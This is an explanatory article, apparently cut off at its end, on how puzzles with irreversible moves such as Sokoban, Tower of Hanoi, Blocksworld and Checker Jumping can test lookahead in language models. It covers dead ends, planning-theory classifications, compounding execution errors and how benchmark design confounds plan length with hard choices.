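# Puzzles with Irreversible Moves as Tests of Lookahead in Language Models and Agents

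## What lookahead is and how a puzzle can test it

Lookahead means choosing a move by what it makes possible or impossible later, not only by its immediate effect. Puzzles are convenient for testing it because they have few rules, a computer can check every move, and in some of them a legal early move can make the goal unreachable. Researchers now give such puzzles to language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Three puzzles are especially common. In Sokoban, a Japanese computer game from 1981, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks of different sizes one at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time.

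### A board that one push can lose

The Sokoban player walks up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond the box is free. Pushing two boxes at once is impossible, and so is pulling. Here is a board with a single box:

```
######
#.   #
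## $@#
###  #
######
```

The # signs are walls, the full stop is the goal, $ is the box and @ is the player.

A *state* is a complete description of the puzzle at one moment. On this board, it consists only of the player's square and the box's square, so with nine floor squares there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible states. A *plan* is a sequence of moves that leads from the starting state to the goal. The shortest plan here has seven moves: down, left, up, right, up, left, left. The player walks round to the square below the box, pushes it up into the top row, walks round to its right and pushes it left twice. *SokoBench* (2026), a set of Sokoban tests for language models, describes the usual shorthand, in which capitals mark pushes. In this shorthand, the plan is dlUruLL.

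The obvious first move, pushing the box left, makes the puzzle unsolvable. The player already stands beside the box, and the push brings it from three squares away from the goal to two, counting rows plus columns. But it also puts the box in a corner, with walls to its left and below. The player would have to stand inside the left wall to push the box right, or inside the lower wall to push it up, so the box can never move again. A state from which the goal cannot be reached is called a *dead end* (Sokoban players say deadlock), and the legal move that led there is a *fatal move*. Nothing on the board shows that the puzzle is lost, and the player can keep walking around indefinitely.

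The player can get to all four sides of the box, so there are four possible first pushes:

| First push | Steps needed to get into position | Box's distance to the goal afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 | dead end |
| Up | 2 | 2 | still solvable |
| Right | 4 | 4 | dead end |
| Down | 2 | 4 | dead end |

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, formalizes these ideas. The goal distance of a state is the length of the shortest path from it to a goal state, or infinity if there is no path, and a dead end is a state whose goal distance is infinite. The starting state above has a goal distance of 7, and the left push makes it infinite. Nobody attempting a puzzle can see the goal distance directly, so they rely on a substitute, such as how far the box is from its goal square. The substitute may look promising even in a dead end. Hoffmann calls such a state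 an unrecognized dead end, and a search program can enter one without detecting it.

### Solvers, reasoning models and agents

A *solver* is a conventional search program that finds a plan or proves that none exists. The simplest kind uses breadth-first search, which *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out for Sokoban. The program stores each state as the player's square and the set of squares with boxes on them. It tries all four moves from the starting state, then all four from each new state it reaches, until the boxes stand on the goals. Because it reaches every state one move away before any state two moves away, the first plan it finds is also a shortest one. If it runs out of new states without reaching the goal, no plan exists, so a program can prove that a push was fatal by searching from the position after it. With 72 states this takes a moment, but Sokoban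 in general is PSPACE-complete, as *SokoBench* notes, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the boards grow.

Nobody builds a program like that into a language model, so any looking ahead it does has to happen in its internal calculations or in the text it writes. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this working a chain of thought and notes that it takes extra computation each time someone uses the model. On the board above, a model could use its chain of thought to try the left push, notice the corner and take the push back before making a real move.

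An *agent* is a model with tools and memory that can act, see the result and act again. In Sokoban an agent might make three moves, look at the new board and make three more. Seeing the new board helps with many kinds of mistake, but if the agent has pushed a box into a corner, no later move can get it out.

### Why the fatal move has to look good

The left push and the up push both leave the box two squares from the goal. A model that makes the *greedy choice*, the move that looks best immediately, has no reason to prefer up and some reason to prefer left, which needs no walking. The pushes differ only in what can happen afterwards. So a model that chooses correctly on many boards, each with a new layout, is probably working out consequences, since a greedy model would be right about as often as the best-looking move is.

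Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this intuition in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Their greedy player gives every available move $a$ in state $s$ a score $\hat{u}(s,a)$ and takes the move with the highest score. For any state where the scores rank one move above another, and any plan length of two or more moves, they can construct a world that agrees with those scores but in which the greedy player earns nothing and the best plan earns an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several candidate plans does not solve the problem, because however many the player keeps, there is a world in which it discards the best plan after the first step. There are also worlds in which every step-by-step scorer earns nothing, while a player that simulates just one move ahead does as well as possible.

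These are worst cases in worlds built for the purpose, so they don't show how often a real puzzle behaves this way. They also depend on the score leaving out later consequences. If training has already built knowledge of those consequences into the score, choosing moves by it would avoid the trap without any simulation.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment closer to practice, in which a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, answered questions by stepping through a network of linked facts. They labeled steps that scored best immediately but led to bad outcomes "myopic traps". Greedy selection often took a trap at the first step, while a version with lookahead mostly avoided it. The difference between the methods disappeared when the researchers forced the correct first step, and every method failed when they forced the trap. This is good evidence that the early choice caused the failures,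 at least in this setting, which is very different from a box-pushing puzzle.

### Succeeding without lookahead

Two rules of thumb solve the small board above: never push a box into a corner that is not a goal, and otherwise push the box closer to a goal. The first rule rules out left and down, and the second rules out right, which leaves up. The same rules determine both of the remaining pushes. A model that knew this basic Sokoban advice could therefore pass the test without predicting any future state. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes Sokoban as a game in which local decisions fail and the player must work out how all the boxes interact before starting. That seems about right for hard levels, but it is false for this board.

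The Tower of Hanoi has the same problem in a worse form, because a perfect list of moves looks the same whichever strategy produced it. *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming* (McAllister, 1985) summarizes work from the 1970s by the psychologist Herbert Simon, who found four or five strategies that all solve the puzzle in the minimum number of moves. Some require understanding how the puzzle breaks down into smaller copies of itself, while others require only following a pattern in the sequence of moves or remembering earlier solutions.

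A language model may solve a puzzle from memory, since its training text may contain the answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used puzzles partly because established mathematics tests may have leaked into the training data, whereas a puzzle's size can be adjusted at will. Changing the size helps less when the puzzle is famous and one short procedure solves every size. New layouts protect better against memorised answers. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) generates its own Sokoban levels by starting from a solved board and pulling the boxes backwards, which also guarantees that every level has a solution.

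A puzzle can also be solved by luck. On the small board, a player choosing at random among the available pushes gets the first one right one time in four and the second one time in two, after which only the winning push is left, so random play solves the puzzle one time in eight. Random moves solve only 0.5% of the 225 larger levels that Zhang and colleagues use, which have one to three boxes each, so a model that solves 0.4% of them has not shown any lookahead.

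### Failing for some other reason

A lost level is no easier to interpret, because a model needs more than lookahead to win. Zhang and colleagues test several of the other requirements separately on the same boards.

A model may fail a puzzle because it misread the board, even if it planned well. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that accepts pictures, correctly gave the row and column of a marked square 83.3% of the time from a text version of the board, but 23.3% of the time from an image.

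It may also misapply a rule that it has learned. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, correctly predicted the outcome of a single move on a text board only 28.7% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. When it was given the contents of the two squares ahead of the player, it was correct 98.3% of the time. So it had learned the rule about pushing but could not find the relevant squares on a grid.

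A model may also lose track of where things are partway through a sequence of moves. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Sokoban game in which the model commits to left, left, left, up without looking at the board in between. It miscounts the pushes, and the third left drives a box into a corner. Someone who saw only the final board would record a fatal move and might conclude that the model never thought about corners, even though its mistake was miscounting.

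Some attempts fail without reaching a dead end, because the model hits its limit on moves or output length, or stops early. In the single-answer version of Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct never produced a usable plan because every answer repeated a short cycle of moves until it hit the output limit.

### How slips add up

The remaining rival explanation needs some arithmetic, because it can defeat a model that knows exactly what to do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which is deciding on the steps, from *execution*, which is carrying them out. Suppose the planning is perfect and the model executes each move correctly with probability $p$. If slips are independent and the model never repairs one, the chance that $n$ moves all come out right is

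$$p^n.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi, $n$ grows exponentially with the number of disks, since $D$ disks need at least $2^D - 1$ moves. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. At $p = 0.999$, or one slip per thousand moves, the model finishes eight disks about 77% of the time and ten disks about 36% of the time. At $p = 0.99$, which would be an excellent score on most tests, it finishes eight disks about 8% of the time and ten disks almost never.

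By this formula, the success rate drops to $s$ at a length of $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ moves. It reaches one half at about 69 moves when $p = 0.99$ and at about 693 when $p = 0.999$. A model that slips a tenth as often can therefore solve puzzles about ten times as long at the same success rate, even if it is no better at planning.

Real models do not follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues use it only as a guide, and their own experiments show accuracy per step getting worse as a task goes on. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also find that independent slips fit the data badly. They propose that many small, related errors build up inside the model and cause a wrong output only once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: $r$, a rate of background noise, and $q$, roughly the number of different ways to go wrong.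 When $q = 2$ it simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ measures the length of the task. Take $r$ to be one in 100,000. Accuracy is then almost 100% at length 100, about 67% at length 300 and about 10% at length 1,000. Independent slips that gave the same 67% in the middle would give 88% and 26% at the two ends. The threshold model therefore produces a long stretch of near-perfect results followed by a steep fall.

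Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three models and eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, with some systematic deviations and one failure. They offer it as an alternative to the claim by Shojaee and colleagues that reasoning itself collapses once a puzzle passes a certain size.

If slips cause the failures, catching them should be enough to prevent the failures, and this worked for the Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate language model call for each move and chose the move by voting across repeated calls. Their system used fairly small, non-reasoning models and completed the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without error.

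## Choosing a puzzle by whether its moves can be undone

The twenty-disk system did not have to avoid fatal moves, because a player in Tower of Hanoi can always take a disk back to the peg it came from. In Sokoban, the player is not allowed to pull a box back. A puzzle is *reversible* if the player can undo every legal move with further legal moves. Published tests often mix reversible and irreversible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues use Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, River Crossing and Checker Jumping, and only Checker Jumping has dead ends. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) combines the reversible Blocksworld with two irreversible problems, Sokoban and Spanner.

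### Hoffmann's four classes

Hoffmann describes an action by three lists of facts. The preconditions must be true before the action, which then makes the facts on its add list true and those on its delete list false. For example, driving a van from one town to another requires the van to be in the first town, adds the fact that it is in the second, and deletes the fact that it is in the first.

An action is invertible if some other action is available straight afterwards that adds exactly what it deleted and deletes exactly what it added. (Two further conditions make sure that the listed effects really occur.) Driving back inverts driving. If every action in a problem is invertible and the starting state is solvable, the problem has no dead ends. Whatever the player has done so far, they can undo it in reverse order and then follow a plan from the start. Writing $gd(s)$ for the goal distance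 of a state, and $s_k$ for a state reached after $k$ moves from the start $s_0$, this gives

$$gd(s_k) \le k + gd(s_0).$$

A problem can also lack dead ends even if some of its moves are permanent. In Tireworld, a problem about changing wheels, the solver cannot deflate a tire after inflating it, but nothing in the problem requires a flat tire. Hoffmann calls such problems harmless.

When a puzzle has dead ends, a search program needs a way to detect them. It usually relies on a *heuristic*, a formula that estimates the distance to the goal. Hoffmann studies a heuristic that ignores delete lists, the facts each action makes false. Its estimate is the length of the shortest plan in a simplified problem where nothing that is true ever becomes false. If the simplified problem has no plan, the real one has none either, so the heuristic returns infinity and the program can discard the state. This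 works in Rovers, where a rover may pick up the only soil sample and then be unable to reach the lander. It fails in Mystery, where vehicles burn fuel that they cannot replace. The simplified problem never uses up any fuel, so the heuristic still finds plans when the real vehicle is stranded.

Hoffmann sorted 30 standard planning problems in this way, placing each by its worst case:

| Class | Can every move be reversed? | Dead ends | Example | Problems |
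|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Yes, in one move | None | Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld | 10 |
| Harmless | No | None | Tireworld | 10 |
| Recognized | No | The heuristic detects all of them | Rovers | 4 |
| Unrecognized | No | The heuristic misses some | Mystery | 6 |

Two thirds of these problems therefore have no fatal moves. The line between the last two classes depends on the heuristic, and a language model may miss quite different dead ends, but the classification is still a rough guide to which dead ends are easy to spot.

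Undoing a move may also take several steps. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of actions restores the original state, whichever state in the set the player started from. They claim only that irreversible actions might lead to dead ends, and Tireworld shows that some do not.

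### Sokoban

No single move in Sokoban undoes a push, but on open floor the player can restore the board in nine moves. They walk round the box in four, push it back, and return to their starting square in four more. This works only if walls and other boxes leave room for the walk, so some pushes can be undone while others make the puzzle unsolvable, and the player has to work out which from the layout.

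The small board in the previous section had a box in a corner. A wall without a goal is less obvious, because the box can still move:

```
#######
#  $  #
#  @  #
#  .  #
#######
```

The player has just pushed the box up from the middle row. Before that push, they could have walked round to the top and solved the level with one push down. Now they can push the box left or right along the wall, but to push it down they would have to stand inside the wall.

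Boxes can also block each other:

```
before      after
######      ######
#.$ .#      #.$$.#
#  $ #      #  @ #
#  @ #      #    #
######      ######
```

After the upward push, each box is one square from a goal and neither can ever move. The player would have to stand where the right box is to push the left box left, and where the left box is to push the right box right. The position before the push was solvable in ten moves (ruulLdRdrU). The two rules of thumb that solved the earlier board, avoiding corners and otherwise pushing a box closer to a goal, both allow the upward push.

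Hoffmann's heuristic detects all three of these dead ends, since the boxes cannot reach their goals in the simplified problem either. Sokoban is not among the 30 problems, but a position that the heuristic misses is easy to find. Suppose two boxes stand apart against the same wall, which has one goal square, and the other goal square is in the middle of the room. Neither box can leave the wall, so one of them will never reach a goal square. In the simplified problem, a goal square stays free after a box arrives, so both boxes can share it. If the puzzle only requires every box to stand on some goal square, the heuristic returns a finite number and misses the dead end. Sokoban written this way belongs in the unrecognized class.

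Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, say), however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in that class, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all the others. Hearn and Demaine's *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* strengthens an earlier proof by showing that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete even without barriers on the board.

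A puzzle can be this hard without having any fatal moves. The same paper proves that sliding-block puzzles, where the player can always slide a piece back, are PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem in the class PSPACE). PSPACE-hardness also describes how difficulty grows over all possible boards, so it is a poor guide to the difficulty of a particular small one.

### Wrong moves that only cost time

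In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a tower from peg A to peg C, with peg B as a spare. The shortest plan takes seven moves and begins by moving the smallest disk to C. A player who puts it on B by mistake can then move it to C and continue as planned, finishing in eight moves.

The mistake costs more if the player does not notice it. A common rule for the puzzle alternates two kinds of move: shift the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction (from C it goes round to A), then make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. If the first step goes to B when it should go to C, the rule produces this sequence:

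| Move | Disk | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A | B |
| 2 | Middle | A | C |
| 3 | Small | B | C |
| 4 | Large | A | B |
| 5 | Small | C | A |
| 6 | Middle | C | B |
| 7 | Small | A | B |

Every move is legal, and the result is a perfect tower on the wrong peg. Seven more moves would take it to C.

No position in the puzzle is much worse than the start. Let $d_n$ be the largest goal distance of any position with $n$ disks. In the worst case the largest disk is on the wrong peg. The player gathers the smaller disks on the spare peg, which takes at most $d_{n-1}$ moves, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller tower on top of it in $2^{n-1}-1$ moves. So

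$$d_n \le d_{n-1} + 1 + (2^{n-1}-1) = d_{n-1} + 2^{n-1},$$

and since $d_1 = 1$, no position is more than $2^n - 1$ moves from the goal.

Tower of Hanoi is still hard for a greedy player because obvious measures of progress rarely change. Hoffmann shows that the heuristic's value in this puzzle is the number of disks not yet in their final position. With eight disks, the count stays at eight for the first 127 moves of the shortest plan and falls at move 128, when the largest disk reaches its peg. A player who knows the alternating rule can solve the puzzle without such a measure.

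Blocksworld has a case where the greedy choice is actually wrong. The player may move any block that has nothing on top of it, either to the table or onto another uncovered block, and can always put it back. In a problem that the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s, C starts on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is A on B on C:

```
start      goal
            A
C           B
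A B         C
```

The shortest plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first of these achieves neither part of the goal. Starting with B onto C achieves one part immediately but leaves both blocks on top of A. The player then has to move B to the table, C to the table, B back onto C and A onto B, for a total of five moves. Starting with the other part, A on B, also takes five moves. The player moves C to the table and A onto B, then has to take A off again, put B onto C and put A back onto B.

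The Sussman problem tests whether a player looks past the immediate gain, but a player who doesn't needs only two extra moves, and a test that accepts any valid plan won't detect them.

Finding *some* plan in Blocksworld is easy at any size. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most $2(n-1)$ moves for $n$ blocks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, often uses this method in its working. The method needs very little lookahead, although it does need accurate record-keeping when there are hundreds of blocks.

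Finding a *shortest* plan is harder because blocks can block each other's moves in a circle. Suppose A is on C, B is on D, and the goal is to swap A and B. A cannot go onto D until B has left, and B cannot go onto C until A has left, so one of them must first go on the table, which adds a move. In larger problems the circles overlap, and putting one well-chosen block aside can break several of them. Having to choose the smallest set of blocks to put aside makes the problem NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

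Shojaee and colleagues use a version with only three stacks, which rules out the easy method of spreading all the blocks out. The moves can still be undone. They describe the goal as rearranging the blocks in the fewest moves, but their checker tests only whether each move is legal and the final arrangement is correct.

In River Crossing, the remaining reversible puzzle in their set, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. The boat cannot travel empty, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The people who have just crossed can always row back to restore the previous arrangement. Leaving an actor with another actor's agent but without their own breaks the rules, so it ends the attempt without creating a dead end.

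A river-crossing puzzle with two pairs and a two-person boat can be solved in five crossings. The number of people on the far bank after each crossing is 2, 1, 3, 2 and 4, so a player who insists on increasing it every time gets stuck after the first crossing. This gives the player a reason to think ahead that is unrelated to irreversible moves.

A reversible puzzle is guaranteed to have no dead ends only if its starting state is solvable. The river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds only three people. A boat for four makes it solvable and rather easy, since one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time.

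### Dead ends that a simple rule avoids

Checker Jumping starts with red checkers on the left of a row, blue checkers on the right, and one empty square between them. The goal is to make the two colors swap sides. Red checkers move only right and blue checkers only left, either by sliding into the empty square or by jumping into it over one checker of the other color. Because checkers can't move backward, every move is irreversible.

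With two checkers on each side, the game starts at `RR_BB`. If red slides twice, giving `R_RBB` and then `_RRBB`, no legal move remains and the puzzle is lost.

The shortest plan has eight moves, and every plan has the same length here because each one needs the same number of slides and jumps. Up to swapping the colors, there is only one:

`RR_BB`, `R_RBB`, `RBR_B`, `RBRB_`, `RB_BR`, `_BRBR`, `B_RBR`, `BBR_R`, `BB_RR`

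The opening move can be either color. After a red opening, the player has a real choice at three positions, and each time one of the two options is fatal:

| Position | Good move | Fatal move |
|---|---|---|
| `R_RBB` | Blue jumps: `RBR_B` | Red slides: `_RRBB` |
| `RBR_B` | Blue slides: `RBRB_` | Red slides: `RB_RB` |
| `RB_BR` | Red jumps: `_BRBR` | Blue slides: `RBB_R` |

After the fatal slide to `RB_RB`, the player still has two legal moves, so the loss is not immediately visible. The other two fatal moves leave the player stuck at once, so looking one move ahead would reveal them.

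A player who chooses randomly among legal moves wins this version one time in eight, and one who jumps whenever possible and otherwise chooses randomly wins half the time. There is also a complete recipe, which alternates between the colors in runs of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 moves with two checkers a side, and 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 with three. The pattern continues for larger boards, and once the player knows which color to move, only one move is legal. A model that had learned this recipe could therefore solve the puzzle without considering alternatives.

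Spanner is a planning problem in which a worker walks from a shed to a gate, collecting spanners on the way, and uses them to tighten the nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The worker can walk only toward the gate, so leaving too many spanners behind makes the problem unsolvable.

The one-way corridor comes from the particular puzzle, not the general rules. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which separates the rules (the "domain") from the puzzle (the "task"). The domain file in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) has three actions: walk, pick up a spanner and tighten a nut. Walking only requires a link from the current location to the next one, and each task lists its own links. A task with links in both directions would let the worker go back for a missing spanner, so the dead ends would disappear.

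Whether a missed spanner is a dead end also depends on how many spanners there are. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022) treats every missed spanner as a dead end, which is correct when there are as many nuts as spanners. With spares, the worker can miss some and still finish. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) requires equal numbers of spanners and nuts, with at most one spanner at each location, so that the worker needs every spanner.

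Hoffmann's heuristic overlooks many of these dead ends. A worker who reaches the gate with one spanner and three nuts to tighten has lost, but the heuristic solves a simplified problem in which a spanner never wears out, so one is enough.

Spanner is easy for a greedy player, however. *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (2022) solves it with a single rule, which is to reduce the combined count of loose nuts and spanners not yet picked up. Picking up a spanner at the current location takes one action, while walking on to tighten a nut takes at least two, so the worker collects every spanner at a location before leaving it. A short program in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) follows the same approach and solves every task its task generator produces.

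A puzzle with dead ends, even ones that a standard heuristic misses, is a good test of lookahead only if the move that looks best sometimes makes the puzzle unsolvable. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, three models each solved all 45 Spanner tasks but no more than 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks. These results fit that explanation, though the Sokoban tasks also needed much longer plans.

### Adding commitment to a reversible puzzle

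A test can penalize wrong moves even if the puzzle doesn't. The simplest way is to limit the number of moves. The number of moves left, $b$, then becomes part of the state. Because $b$ only ever falls, no move is fully reversible any more, and a state $s$ is a dead end exactly when

$$gd(s) > b.$$

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, the goal is still seven moves away after a wrong first move. With a limit of seven, only six moves remain, so the player can no longer solve the puzzle. With a limit of eight, the player has exactly enough moves to recover, provided they notice the mistake immediately. With a limit of 14, they can build the whole tower on the wrong peg and have exactly enough moves left to transfer it.

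Requiring the shortest plan has the same effect as limiting the number of moves to the starting state's goal distance, except that the player may not know that distance. In the Sussman problem, the distance is three. Putting B on C first leaves two moves for a task that then needs four, so the greedy choice now loses. For Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues accept any list of legal moves that reaches the goal, even if it is not the shortest.

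A test can also commit a model to its moves by not letting it revise its answer. In a *single-turn* test, the model gives its whole plan in one answer, whereas in an *interactive* test it gives a few moves at a time and sees the new state after each turn. Suppose a model knows the correct seven-move solution to the three-disk Tower of Hanoi but writes B instead of C in the first move. The second move would then put the middle disk on top of the small one, so a checking program would reject the plan as illegal at that point. A player with a physical board would see the problem and could fix it with one extra move.

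If the model detects a mistake, it can still revise its plan in its chain of thought or write extra moves that repair the error. A fixed answer therefore mainly tests whether the model keeps track of the state while it writes. A move limit makes the score depend more on choosing good moves, but even a perfect score under a tight limit may come from a memorized rule. In Tower of Hanoi, a player needs only the alternating rule and the right starting direction, which is toward the goal peg for an odd number of disks and toward the spare peg for an even number.

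Designers can also add an undo button to Sokoban. Hoffmann points out that letting a search retract its steps does not remove the difference between the classes. Problems that had dead ends become problems that require backtracking. A Sokoban player with an undo button still has to recognize that the level is lost and know how many moves to take back.

The following comparison assumes the versions described above, with a solvable starting position unless the table says otherwise.

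| Puzzle | Source of commitment | Known shortcut | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes that the player cannot reverse | Rules about corners and walls, which solve only easy boards | A fatal push, but also a misread board, a lost position or too few moves |
| Tower of Hanoi | None in the rules; a move limit or a fixed answer | The alternating rule, for any number of disks | A slip in a long sequence, a wrong starting direction or an answer that is too long |
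| Blocksworld | None in the rules; a move limit or a demand for the shortest plan | Unstack everything, then rebuild (if there is enough table space) | Losing track of the blocks; if the plan must be shortest, also a poor choice of order |
| Checker Jumping | Every move, since no checker goes back | Alternating runs of moves with fixed lengths | A fatal move, a miscounted run or an illegal backward move |
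| River Crossing | None in the rules; a move limit or a fixed answer | Remembered solutions for a few pairs; one pair as ferrymen when the boat holds four | A broken safety rule, unwillingness to bring people back, or a puzzle with no solution |
| Spanner | Walking past a spanner that the worker will need | Pick up every spanner | A missed spanner or misread links, rarely a lack of lookahead |

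## Telling long plans from hard choices when setting the difficulty

In a puzzle with irreversible moves, a wrong move can make a level unsolvable, but some levels may contain no such moves. Testers usually make levels harder by making them bigger, which changes several things at once. In Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved 77.3% of one-box levels but only 53.3% of three-box levels when it read the board as text and gave its whole plan in one answer. Extra boxes mean a longer plan, more pushes to choose from, more ways to make the level unsolvable and more to keep track of, so the drop in success doesn't show which of these caused the extra failures.

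### Four ways to make a level harder

*Plan length* is the number of moves in the shortest plan. A longer plan gives the model more chances to slip, and a small chance of slipping on each move adds up quickly, but the plan requires no lookahead if a simple rule determines every move.

The *number of options per move* matters a great deal for a solver that tries every sequence of moves, since $b$ options at each of $n$ moves give $b^n$ sequences. It matters less for a player who can easily recover from a bad choice. Someone crossing an empty warehouse has up to four options at every step, but a wrong turn only delays them.

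The *number of fatal options* determines how far luck will carry a player. If the $i$-th state on the way has $b_i$ legal moves and $f_i$ of them are fatal, a player choosing at random avoids all the fatal ones with probability

$$\prod_i \left(1 - \frac{f_i}{b_i}\right).$$

For the three choices in Checker Jumping with two checkers a side, this gives the one chance in eight mentioned earlier.

The last quantity is the *delay*, the number of moves before a lost position can be recognized as lost. The fatal slide to `RB_RB` in Checker Jumping has a delay of two, because the game then lasts exactly two more moves, whichever the player picks. To reject the slide by lookahead, the player has to think three moves ahead, counting the slide itself. The delay also depends on what the player can recognize. A Sokoban player who checks for cornered boxes sees that kind of loss at once, while one who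 doesn't may never notice it.

| Puzzle | Shortest plan | Most legal moves at once | Fatal moves on offer along the plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Sokoban corridor, 100 squares | 98 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Checker Jumping, 2 a side | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0, 2 and 0 |
| The small one-box Sokoban board | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0, if the player checks corners |

A puzzle therefore requires lookahead mainly when a tempting move makes it unsolvable and the failure becomes apparent only later. Asking for the shortest plan can also create a need for lookahead. Longer plans and more options can make lookahead more laborious, but they don't make it necessary.

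Hoffmann's exit distance, a related measure for search programs, counts the moves from a state to the nearest one where one more move lowers the heuristic's estimate. At the start of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the exit distance under his heuristic is 127. In 12 of his 30 planning domains, it stays below a fixed limit however large the problem gets. One of these is Gripper, where a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. Adding a hundred balls makes the plan much longer but doesn't make any decision harder. A dead end that the heuristic does not detect has an infinite exit distance.

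Breadth and depth also seem to be separate sources of difficulty for language models. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies latent planning, which a model does in its internal calculations without writing it out. Larger models coped better with many alternatives but could plan only slightly deeper than smaller ones.

### SokoBench's corridor

*SokoBench* increases plan length and almost nothing else. Each level is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box somewhere between them. This one has eight floor squares:

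```
##########
#@  $   .#
##########
```

The solution is to go right six times (rrRRRR). A corridor with $\ell$ floor squares takes $\ell - 2$ moves, wherever the box starts. The researchers used lengths from 5 to 100 in steps of 5 and presented each corridor in four orientations, which gave 80 maps. They gave the models the rules and one solved example, then asked for the whole plan in a single answer. Each model tried every map eight times, giving 32 answers per length. An answer counted only if it matched the single shortest plan exactly, so a model that stepped back once and then solved the level would have failed.

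Three reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B) were fairly accurate on short corridors, but their accuracy fell rapidly at medium lengths and they failed almost completely on long ones. The decline became consistent beyond about 25 moves. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had an odd peak around length 50, which the researchers suspect comes from memorization.

No push in these corridors can make the puzzle unsolvable, because the box can only move toward the goal and the wall behind the goal stops it from going too far. Pushes are still irreversible, since the player can't get past the box to push it back. The corridor is harmless in Hoffmann's classification, and the greedy choice is always correct. The solution to every corridor is one letter repeated, even though *SokoBench* recommends Sokoban because, unlike Tower of Hanoi, it has no simple pattern that a player can repeat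 on larger versions.

The difficult part is counting, because a model has to work out the length of a row of nearly identical characters and then write the right number of moves. The researchers largely agree, suggesting that a small chance of miscounting at each square compounds along the corridor. They acknowledge that their levels test counting and state tracking without the deadlocks of ordinary Sokoban. They also found that results depended on the corridor's orientation, which should not affect planning but changes the map's text, since a vertical corridor has many line breaks.

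Some answers left the player on the goal square, where the box should have been. The researchers take this as a sign that the model ignored walls and boxes, but it could equally be a counting error. Their distance measure adds up the written moves without checking for obstacles, so one extra move would put the player there.

On long corridors, the models often reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments). In the written reasoning, the researchers found models repeating the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of space. The researchers interpret this as aimless wandering by a model that does not remember which states it has visited. That may be right, but a corridor offers no alternative routes, so the loops are better evidence that the models lost their place than that they searched badly.

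The first version of *SokoBench*, from January 2026, nevertheless concluded that the results suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reports the same decline after 25 moves but attributes it to "non-recoverable error accumulation" when a model writes its answer in one pass. It names character counting and simple state tracking as the likely obstacles, rather than the inherent architectural limitations mentioned in the first version.

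The revised conclusion fits the experiment much better. A limit on forward planning should show up where planning makes a difference, and here the player only has to keep going. The errors are non-recoverable because of the answer format and the scoring. A model that submits one letter too few fails, even though someone playing the level could take another step after stopping one square short.

### Estimating plan length with h_add

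A tester who wants to control plan length can use a solver to find the shortest plan for small problems, but this becomes slow as problems grow, so a quick estimate is useful. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared several estimates in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They generated 200 problems in each of seven planning domains and used breadth-first search to find the shortest plans, excluding any problem the search could not solve within 12 moves and 5,000 states.

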